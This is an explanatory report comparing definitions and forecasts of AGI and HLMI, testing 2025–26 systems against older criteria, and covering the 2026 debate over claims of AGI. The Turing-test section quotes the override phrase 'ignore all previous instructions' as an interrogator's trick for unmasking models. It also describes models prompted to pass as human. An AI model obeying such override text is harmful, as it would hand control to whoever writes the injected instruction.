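| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | Typical human | None | Included | One | Anywhere; each respondent | 2040 |
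| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than workers | Included | Many allowed | Feasible is enough; each respondent | 2042 |
| Transformative AI | Any, if the effect is large enough | None | None | Not stated | Either | In use across society; each forecaster | About 2050 (Cotra, 2020) |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | None | Not excluded | Many allowed | Not stated | No forecast |
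| Amodei's powerful AI | Most relevant fields | Nobel Prize winner | None | Only through a computer | One model, many copies | Not stated | Late 2026 or early 2027 (Anthropic) |
| "Expert" level, Google DeepMind | Wide range of tasks | 90th percentile of skilled adults | None | Excluded | One | Anywhere; researchers with tests | No forecast |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | Ten mental abilities, not jobs | Well-educated adult | None | Excluded | One | Anywhere; test scores | No forecast |
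| LEAP's AGI | 90% of tasks in every desk occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Five times human cost | Excluded | One | On sale; majority of panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Automated coder | Software engineering | The company's own engineers | Not stated | None involved | Many allowed | Inside an AI company; what the company would prefer | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI research | World's best researchers, without AI | Not stated | None involved | Many allowed | Inside an AI company; what the company would prefer | Probably 2027 |
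| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts | Not stated | Excluded | One | Anywhere; each forecaster | 35–65% before 2028 |

The human standard that AI must match has generally risen, from a typical member of a profession to someone in the top tenth, a leading expert or a Nobel laureate. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, as they use a well-educated adult as the standard.

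Definitions of AGI now require less physical work than they once did. None of the five expert surveys of 2012–2019 excluded manual jobs. Neither did Mark Gubrud's 1997 description of AGI, quoted by METR, which required systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. The definition that METR now describes as common covers only cognitive tasks. This change alone could make a forecast many years earlier if the forecaster expects robots to develop slowly.

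The automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher are narrower still, each covering one occupation. People interested in AGI follow these milestones because automated researchers might quickly build more general systems, but a forecast of when either milestone will be reached does not cover when those systems would follow.

On cost, LEAP's definition falls between the two older ones. It allows machines to cost up to five times as much as humans, while Müller and Bostrom set no limit and Grace and colleagues require machines to be cheaper than humans. LEAP also requires a product on sale, whereas Grace and colleagues accept a machine that nobody has built yet.

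LEAP's definition of AGI is stricter than Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI in some ways and looser in others, so either could be met first. Suppose a company sells a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at every desk job, but charges three times their pay. The panel could vote that AGI exists, but the system wouldn't count as HLMI because it costs more than the workers and can't repair a roof. Now suppose a laboratory has specialised machines that together can do every job, including roofing, better and more cheaply than people, but sells none of them. These machines would count as HLMI but wouldn't meet LEAP's definition of AGI.

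Even so, definitions don't explain every difference between current forecasts. TED-AI has to match top experts, a higher standard than LEAP's 90th-percentile professional, yet Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The LEAP experts gave AI only a 25% chance of meeting their standard by 2039. LEAP's limit on cost, its requirement of a commercial product and its panel vote might account for a few years of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also assumed no deliberate slowdown, and they wrote six months after the LEAP survey, when METR's new estimate was available. But most of the gap of more than a decade probably comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

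## Whether current systems meet the older criteria

Some of the events that forecasters predicted dates for in the 2010s may already have happened. The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 clearly meet some of the older criteria and clearly fail others. For the rest, nobody can tell, because the wording is too vague or nobody has run the test as written.

### The Turing test

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell. Turing suggested five minutes of conversation but didn't specify who the interrogators should be or how much they should know about machines.

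*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports results of this test with 126 students in San Diego and 158 online workers. Jones and Bergen first released results in 2025. Each interrogator had five minutes to question a human and an AI system in side-by-side chat windows. Participants played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human answering questions. The conversations had a median of eight messages in about four minutes.

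The AI systems were three language models and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In some games, the researchers gave the model a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with background such as recent news. In others, they also told it to adopt the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI as the human.

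| System | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who can't tell a machine from a person should judge the machine to be the human about half the time, and LLaMa with the persona came close to that. But interrogators who guessed without paying attention would also do so about half the time, which is why the researchers included ELIZA. Interrogators usually recognised ELIZA, so they could tell a poor imitation from a person.

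Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, which is odd because a perfect imitation would be chosen only about half the time. They detected a difference between GPT-4.5 and the humans but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each candidate with their own idea of how humans and machines behave, and a model can fit their idea of a human better than a real person does. They suggest that the humans might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

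Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute conversations, in case five minutes was too short to expose a good imitation. 205 online workers played 396 games, and the median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

Current systems therefore pass the standard Turing test with ordinary judges, provided someone tells them how to act. We don't yet know whether they would pass with skilled judges. In the five-minute study, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried tricks such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few people did this, and they may have been better judges anyway, but experts would presumably use such tricks all the time. Jones and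 Bergen leave expert interrogators, rewards for correct answers and conversations of an hour or more to future work. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor involves this harder kind of test, with two-hour interviews.

Other researchers have used language models as the judges. *Inverse Turing Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, has them judge 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's study. Such results can show how well machines detect machines, but they can't settle whether a human expert would be fooled.

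### Why a pass does not imply HLMI

Müller and Bostrom expected a machine with HLMI to pass the Turing test, so if every machine had failed it, that would have been good evidence that HLMI did not exist. Some machines now pass, so that evidence is gone, but passing doesn't show that a machine can work as a nurse or a bookkeeper.

In Jones and Bergen's study, giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its score from 36% to 73% but taught it no professional skills, such as nursing or bookkeeping. Interrogators were also unusually accurate when they identified the human because that person didn't know something. A machine that could do the work of most professions would have to hide much of its knowledge to pass. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen describes the test as increasingly a measure of humanlikeness. According to *RogueAI* (2026), few researchers regard success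 in casual imitation games as robust evidence of intelligence.

Some earlier forecasters gave the Turing test more weight. Müller and Bostrom write that Baum and the Goertzels assumed it captured all and only the intelligent behaviour of humans. That assumption implies that a machine that passes also has the rest of human intelligence, but GPT-5, which passed, did very badly at storing new long-term memories in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. The median respondent in Baum and the Goertzels' 2009 survey expected a pass in 2040. If respondents had a short chat with an ordinary judge in mind, AI reached the milestone about fifteen years early.

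### "Weakly general AI" on Metaculus

In January 2020 Metaculus opened a question titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which replaced the general idea of AGI with four specific tests. Metaculus later changed the title to refer to the first "weakly general AI system". The site's "AGI" date from 2020 and its current date for "general AI" therefore come from different questions.

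A single system must pass all four tests, which the question describes as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human".

The **Turing test** criterion requires a system to "reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver ...". The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest last held in 2019. According to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, winning silver required a machine to convince judges that the human was the AI. GPT-4.5 did this in 73% of Jones and Bergen's games. But the criterion doesn't specify the length of the conversation, the choice of judges, or the pass rate that counts as reliable. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. Unlike a fixed exam, it lets a judge keep probing a weakness. Current systems meet the criterion if lay judges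 and 15 minutes are enough, but otherwise it can't be determined whether they do.

**Winograd schemas.** The system must score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande. In "The piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", the reader must work out what "it" refers to, and replacing "wide" with "narrow" changes the answer. OpenAI reported 87.5% on WinoGrande for GPT-4 in 2023. Models have improved so much since then that they almost certainly meet this condition.

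**SAT mathematics.** The system must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages. That took a score of 600 in 2016, and OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4. The training data must also include fewer than ten SAT exams. Companies train large models on much of the public web, which includes many practice exams, and rarely publish the full contents of their training data. The rule was meant to stop a system from memorising the exam, but it may disqualify models that could pass without memorising it. A company could remove the exams and retrain a model, but it has little reason to spend the money. Leading models have the ability, but outsiders can't tell whether any of them meets the training-data condition.

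The Montezuma's Revenge criterion requires a system to learn the old Atari game from the screen and the standard controls, and to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. At 60 frames a second, that is fewer than 21.6 million frames. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat a standard human benchmark on 57 Atari games, including this one, but it learned from billions of frames. A modern language model might need far less practice because it has read guides to the game, but forecasters could then dispute whether it had learned from the screen. No public demonstration has settled whether current systems meet this criterion.

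The single-system requirement causes more disagreement. Metaculus requires that the system be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or report its progress during the game, and rules out a collection of specialised programs. Suppose a language model writes and trains a separate program to play Montezuma's Revenge, then describes what that program is doing. Some forecasters would call this one system and others two. One trader in Manifold's prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on "no" because of the game and the single-system rule.

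The question as a whole therefore cannot be decided on public evidence. A demonstration could resolve it, as could a credible statement from a developer that its system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen vote. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the successful system and its capabilities, even if the judges accept it only later, so the answer could be a date that has already passed.

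### Why the Metaculus date moved later

The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported a median of January 2026 for this question, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. As that date approached, forecasters moved the median later, and in February 2025 Metaculus showed October 2027. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed May 2027 by July, and the median was April 2027 by August. It then moved later by more than a year.

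| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI (stricter question) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | no figure |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | no figure |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | no figure |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Probably late summer or autumn 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The last row has no exact date, but it is from after June 2026. The weaker Metaculus question had 617 comments that month and 682 by the time its median had moved earlier, to 3 September 2027.

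The move to August 2028 looks as if forecasters had become more pessimistic while AI was improving quickly. But the passing of time could explain most of it. In July 2025 the combined forecast gave a 25% chance by 28 December 2025, 50% by 2 May 2027 and 75% by 9 May 2030. Suppose a forecaster with exactly these probabilities sees 2025 end without the event and changes nothing else. She removes the first 25% and spreads the remaining 75% over the later dates in the same proportions. Her new median is the date by which half of that 75% has accumulated:

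25% + (75% ÷ 2) = 62.5% on the original curve

This point is halfway between the original 50% and 75% dates, so her new median is around November 2028. The actual median in July 2026 was slightly earlier than that. Forecasters could have moved their date back by more than a year just because nobody had passed the tests yet, without expecting AI to improve any more slowly. (The calculation is rough, since it draws a straight line between the two dates and treats a crowd as one person.)

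Forecasters also have to predict whether anyone will run the tests. A company can build a far more capable system without ever testing it on Montezuma's Revenge or removing SAT exams from its training data. The median date is therefore a weaker measure of AI progress than the question's title suggests.

### The stricter "general AI" question

Metaculus has a second question, which asks about the first "general AI" system rather than the first "weakly general" one. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria. One criterion is a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send images and audio as well as text. Another is enough skill with robots to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The tasks need only be "completable by at least some humans", whereas those in the weaker question are easy for a typical graduate.

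No public result shows one system meeting all these criteria. Jones and Bergen's longest conversations lasted an eighth as long as the required Turing test and used only text, and the systems they tested had no bodies.

Because both questions are on the same site, comparing their forecasts is another way to measure how much a definition matters. Forecasters expected the stricter event almost five years after the weaker one in February 2025, and a little over three years after it in the most recent figures. The gap depends on the stricter question's robotics requirement and longer Turing test, but also on which forecasters answered each question.

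Even the stricter question may not match what people mean by AGI. Traders in a small Manifold prediction market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance that it is too weak at 76%. The market's creator worried that a rigid system that couldn't develop really new abilities might pass.

### Tasks from the 2016 survey

In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about 32 narrower milestones and several jobs. Many of these are easier to check than AGI because their wording specifies a task and a human standard. The table gives the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of each. Some of these dates are calculated from the number of years respondents gave, then rounded.

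| Milestone | 50% year | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Undecidable |
| Translate most kinds of text as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Met |
| Write simple algorithms in Python from a specification and examples | 2024 | Met |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Met, on the likely 2016 meaning |
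| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | Not met |
| Do a retail salesperson's job | 2031 | Not met |
| Write fiction good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2049 | Undecidable |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Probably met |

The translation milestone only requires a machine to match someone who speaks both languages but has no skill as a translator, so it can make mistakes that a professional would not. Current language models easily meet this standard for widely spoken languages. A newspaper summary such as "AI will translate as well as humans" would describe a harder test.

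The essay milestone has become ambiguous since 2016, when plagiarism detectors looked for copied text. A language model can write a new essay that passes such a check, but schools now also use software meant to recognise AI writing. If that software counts as a plagiarism detector, whether an essay passes depends on the program and on how the student has edited the text.

For truck driving and retail work, the survey required machines to do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. In 2025 Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston. Driving a motorway route is an important part of the job, but truck drivers also work in bad weather, reach awkward delivery sites and often help with loading. Online chatbots can recommend a coat, but a shop assistant also fetches it from the stockroom and deals with problems in the shop, such as a customer damaging it. The forecast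 years for both jobs are still ahead, so the respondents may still prove right.

Laundry is hard to score because companies' demonstrations of robots folding clothes don't establish that the robots match a shop worker's speed and quality. For the fiction milestone, the difficulty is that the best-seller list reflects sales, which depend on publicity and the author's reputation as well as quality. A machine might already be able to write a novel "good enough" for the list even if none has appeared there, and a bad novel could make the list because its author is famous.

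DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in November 2025 that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so the model's training data may have included some solutions. If the result is sound, AI reached this milestone about 25 years before the 50% date, even though it still can't do a truck driver's job.

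A single outcome can't show whether a 50% date was a good forecast, because respondents thought the event as likely to come after that date as before it. Outcomes for a group of milestones are better evidence. For each of 20 of the 32 milestones, respondents gave at least an even chance of success within ten years, by mid-2026. If their probabilities were accurate, about ten or more of the 20 should have happened. Ten of them involve only language, speech or simple programming, and current systems can probably do most of those. Game-playing programs have reached a few more. In 2019 Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat leading professionals at six-player poker, and in 2020 Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari games. The 2016 researchers therefore don't seem to have been too optimistic about these tasks, though an exact count would depend on several milestones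 whose completion is disputed.

Later surveys kept milestones that AI might already have reached. Grace and colleagues included all 32 in 2023 "regardless of whether the authors would judge them to be achieved". A respondent who thinks a task is already feasible should give it a 100% chance for every future year, while another who reads the wording more strictly may expect it to remain infeasible for many years. Combining their answers gives a future date, but that date doesn't show that the task remains undone or that a 2016 forecast failed.

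Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates for the 32 tasks moved one year earlier on average. Since a year had also passed, the average wait fell by about two years. But the dates for 11 of the tasks moved later. This could reflect greater pessimism about those tasks, or different respondents may have read the same task descriptions more strictly after trying the new language models.

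### Most professions, by kind and by number of workers

Müller and Bostrom's HLMI only has to match typical workers in most professions. The argument that current systems meet this definition rests mainly on short tasks. Andy Matuschak, a software designer and researcher, calls GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it usually handles short intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager. Later models are much stronger, and many can usefully answer questions about tax, medicine or contract law.

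Professional work requires more than short answers. An accountant has to remember what a client said last month, notice that a document is missing and take responsibility for the final figures. OpenAI's own research agents completed an estimated 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If AI fails most tasks of this length in a field where its developers have a strong incentive to make it succeed, it probably doesn't match typical workers across most desk jobs. Employers also need reliable work, and Redwood Research forecasts that AI will be 90% reliable only on software tasks of hours or days.

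These figures don't prove that AI falls short of typical workers, since people fail at tasks too and AI might do better at a different office job. If Müller and Bostrom had asked only about desk jobs, their criterion would probably not be met, though people could disagree about memory, supervision and which jobs to include. But their definition covers all professions, so physical work matters too.

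Counting professions by kind gives each occupation equal weight. Of the more than 900 occupations in the American database O*NET, well over a hundred are in factory and construction work, while nearly all software developers share one entry. A list that merged the machine operators and divided the programmers would make AI appear closer to "most" without any change in its abilities. But on any ordinary list, a machine without a capable body cannot do many of the jobs at all. To do more than half, it would have to succeed at almost all of the remaining desk jobs. The evidence on reliability suggests that current systems do not, so they almost certainly do not meet this criterion.

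Counting by number of workers gives a clearer answer. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020) that 37% of American jobs can be done entirely from home. This is an upper limit for software without a body, since someone working at home can't lift a patient or repair a roof. Even on the very generous assumption that a current AI system could do all of those jobs as well as a typical worker, it would cover only 37% of workers, well short of "most". The largest American occupations include care aides, retail salespeople, fast-food workers and nurses. The share of jobs that can be done from home is generally lower in poorer countries, where more people farm or do other manual work.

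Robots that do a few physical jobs wouldn't change this conclusion. Müller and Bostrom wrote about a single machine, so a driverless truck and a legal chatbot can't be counted together. Even if they could, robots would need to take over a large part of care, cooking, building and shop work to bring the total above half.

The same study allows a rough check against OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, which requires systems to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Jobs that people could do from home, which tend to pay better than average, accounted for 46% of American wages. If wages are a fair measure of value, a system that could do all of these jobs would come close to meeting OpenAI's definition but would remain much further from meeting Müller and Bostrom's. It could meet OpenAI's if it also did a modest amount of physical work, or if value were measured another way. Current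 systems don't do all of the work in these jobs, so they fail on this measure too.

### Every task, better and more cheaply

Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI is easier to test because it covers every task, so a single failure is enough to show that it hasn't been met. One example from their own list of narrower tasks is physically installing the electrical wiring in a new home. Respondents in 2023 gave machines an even chance of being able to do this by 2040. No company has shown a machine that can do the whole job unaided, let alone better and more cheaply than electricians.

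The survey asked only about feasibility, which for the narrower tasks meant that a leading laboratory could build the machine within a year. Some individual verdicts are therefore uncertain, because outsiders don't know what a laboratory could achieve with a year of concentrated effort on folding laundry. The "every task" criterion is still unmet, because laboratories would have to be able to produce machines for wiring, surgery, childcare and all other paid work, each cheaper than the people who do it now.

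Even forecasters who expect very fast progress think a much narrower version of this milestone is still to come. In November 2026 Zvi wrote that there was a substantial chance that AI able to do all digital tasks would arrive in 2027. If AI can't yet do all digital tasks, it can't do all tasks, so the milestone has not been reached. Full automation of labor has not been reached either, since electricians' work is an occupation as well as a set of tasks.

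The absence of HLMI in 2026 is consistent with the earlier forecasts. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median year of 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI as their survey defined it, and the researchers whom Grace's team surveyed in 2016 gave their version a 10% chance by 2025. Both groups therefore saw a 90% chance that those years would pass without HLMI, and their 50% dates are still many years or even decades away.

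## The dispute over who has moved the definition of AGI

No machine meets the definitions of HLMI used in the large surveys, yet some scientists and executives say that AGI is already here. Sceptics say that this group has made the term easier to satisfy, while the group says that sceptics have made it harder. Both sides claim to be using the original meaning.

### The case that the bar has risen

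Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, were among the first to make a serious claim that AGI had arrived. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), they argued that language models had crossed the line between narrow and general systems. Earlier programs did one job, such as diagnosing bacterial infections (MYCIN) or playing chess (Deep Blue). The new models could discuss almost any topic, attempt many kinds of task, and work in dozens of languages and several media. They could also follow instructions for tasks their designers had never thought of, an ability Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider especially important.

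They admit that the models of 2023 made up court cases and got simple sums wrong. But ENIAC, finished in 1945, counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow and unreliable by later standards. In their view, the first AGI can also be a poor one, and a system without flaws would be a superintelligence.

This argument depends on distinguishing generality from level of ability, as Goertzel did when he explained the term's origin. Agüera y Arcas thinks most people no longer make this distinction. In September 2026, Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* quoted him as saying that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence or something like consciousness. Agüera y Arcas points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general.

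In the same article, Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, gives him some support. Bach sets a superhuman standard, saying that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn and reason much better. Goertzel's objection is harder to classify. He says that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, only does things he could do himself, but faster. A machine that can do whatever an experienced researcher can do would seem to be at human level or above, but Goertzel was presumably talking about the work he gives it, and he also says that it lacks a creative spark.

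Four academics at UC San Diego have since made a fuller case. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes in the journal *Nature*. Erika Johnson sets out their reasoning in an article for the university:

1. General intelligence means breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each.
2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability, because individual people have general intelligence without these. It doesn't require a body either. The physicist Stephen Hawking could hardly move and communicated through text and synthesised speech.
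3. People judge each other's intelligence from accumulating evidence, with no single decisive test, and should judge machines in the same way.
4. Language models have passed the first level of evidence (adequate conversation) and the second (olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning). The third level, revolutionary discoveries, is one that very few humans reach.

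They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current models do too.

The third step is the most open to doubt, because abilities that go together in people need not go together in a machine. A student who wins a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly also plan a journey and remember last week's lesson, but a machine that solves the same problems might not be able to. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig similarly warn that a model's success in a law exam shows less than a person's would, because developers may have tuned the model to that kind of question.

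Long-term memory, on which GPT-5 scored very badly, is an example. Chen and colleagues could fairly reply that a person with severe amnesia still has general intelligence. But that person could not do most jobs. So Chen and colleagues may be right that current models are intelligent in the ordinary sense without this having any bearing on when machines will reach HLMI.

These arguments build on an older complaint, often called the AI effect, that whatever machines learn to do stops counting as intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss each newly automated skill as mechanical so that humans remain special. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of chess, which people treated as a proxy for thinking until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. After that, it mattered much less.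 When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, it attracted little attention.

It can be reasonable to abandon a test after a machine passes it. Chess seemed to require general intelligence because the only good players were people, who had many other abilities. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play well without those abilities, so chess was a poor test of general intelligence. Accusing someone of moving the definition is fairer when they said in advance that a test would settle the matter and then refused to accept the result.

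### The case that the bar has fallen

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis replied to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay within about a week. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), they call the essay an "epic act of goal-post shifting". They note that language models could not reliably follow the rules of chess, multiply five-digit numbers or write a biography without inventing facts. They also deny that wide usefulness amounts to general intelligence, pointing out that scientists built the World Wide Web to share papers and it turned out to be good for shopping, but nobody calls it an AGI.

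According to Marcus and Davis, Shane Legg, who had suggested the term to Goertzel, also thought the essay lowered the bar. Marcus had consulted both Legg and Goertzel about his own definition, which requires an AGI to be flexible, general and at least as resourceful and reliable as people. Marcus later dated this to May 2023, but the October 2023 reply says he had written about it the year before. The earlier date would help him, since it would mean he set his standard before ChatGPT came out.

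Some of the 2023 examples are out of date. A model that gets almost full marks in the Putnam competition can presumably multiply five-digit numbers. Reliability is still a problem, though measurements of it differ. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the testing company Artificial Analysis put Astra's hallucination rate at 51% on its knowledge benchmark, while OpenAI's launch figure, from a different test, was 4.2%.

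Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also replied to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they maintain that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They see two later redefinitions. One equates AGI with high benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training on similar questions. The other equates it with doing a large share of economically useful work.

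They still use economic evidence, including an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is consistent, because a generally intelligent machine should be good at many jobs, even if a machine without general intelligence might be too. But the estimate is weak evidence about what AI can do in late 2026, because it is a forecast made before the current models existed and it depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on AI's ability.

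Their other main argument is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, including photographs they have never seen, without reasoning flexibly about anything else. In a study of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources, the two often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

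Agüera y Arcas and Norvig anticipated this kind of argument. They reject the idea that an AGI must be built in a particular way, and say that if an unintelligent system passes a test, researchers should improve the test. The news study fits their position quite well, because the difference it found is in behaviour. A test that rewarded people and machines for admitting uncertainty would have detected it.

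### What the older texts required

Quattrociocchi and colleagues base their account of the original standard partly on a 2007 paper by Legg and Marcus Hutter and a 2014 review by Goertzel. Both texts support that account in part.

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

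Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which could be as simple as a guessing game or as complicated as a city. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. The sum runs over every environment a computer could produce. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to learn from experience. In this respect, the formula supports the emphasis on unfamiliar situations.

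The formula gives much less support to the emphasis on robustness. It produces a weighted total, so an agent that does very well in many environments and fails completely in others can outscore one that performs steadily in all of them. It also counts only the rewards an agent earns and ignores how the agent works inside, so critics of behavioural definitions can't easily cite it in support. It can't show whether a system has reached AGI, because it treats intelligence as a matter of degree, sets no threshold, makes no comparison with humans and can't be calculated exactly.

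Goertzel's review fits their account better. He describes general intelligence as a system's ability to pursue varied goals in varied settings, handle situations its creators did not foresee, and carry knowledge from one context to another. But he presents several approaches to defining it, including a pragmatic one that he associates with the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who proposed in 2005 that human-level AI should be able to do most of the work that people do for pay.

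The economic definition is therefore not a recent distortion of the term. Marcus lists OpenAI's charter among the redefinitions, but it dates from 2018, several years before he wrote his own definition. Gubrud was already referring to industrial and military operations when he first used the phrase in 1997. Marcus has a better case against the reported $100 billion profit threshold, which includes no measure of ability.

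None of these older texts set a threshold that everyone accepted, so both sides can quote them. The forecasting definitions have also become both stricter and looser, since newer ones often set a higher standard of human performance but leave out physical work.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that the "AGI era" was beginning. He worded this cautiously at the launch, saying that people may look back and date AGI to about this time and that "it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Elsewhere he went further, saying he personally thought "we're there". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then announced that "AGI has arrived".

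The AGI Society, which is associated with the main research conference and journal on AGI, examined both claims a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or the evidence that would be enough. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, the interviewer suggested that the definition of AGI was still unsettled, and Brockman agreed.

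Both men had been more specific earlier in the year. According to R&D World, Brockman had said he was "70 to 80% there" when describing how close AGI was. He expected that within a couple of years AI would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Huang had already said, months before his September announcement, that AGI existed, and his example was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He also said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia.

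Since the two men gave no test, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It notes that none is generally accepted. They include the Turing test, Nilsson's employment test and the Wozniak test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. They also include ten tasks that Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in advance, saying that success in at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

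OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether AI can operate a computer. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where tasks involve typing commands. For some of the older tests, including the Turing test, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

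The society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. If AGI has to be a single system, the proof doesn't count as evidence about Astra.

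### Two scores for one model

Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 was especially prominent in the debate. The test is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports two best scores for Astra on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves.

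In the foundation's standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories to fit. The foundation ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
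| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it.

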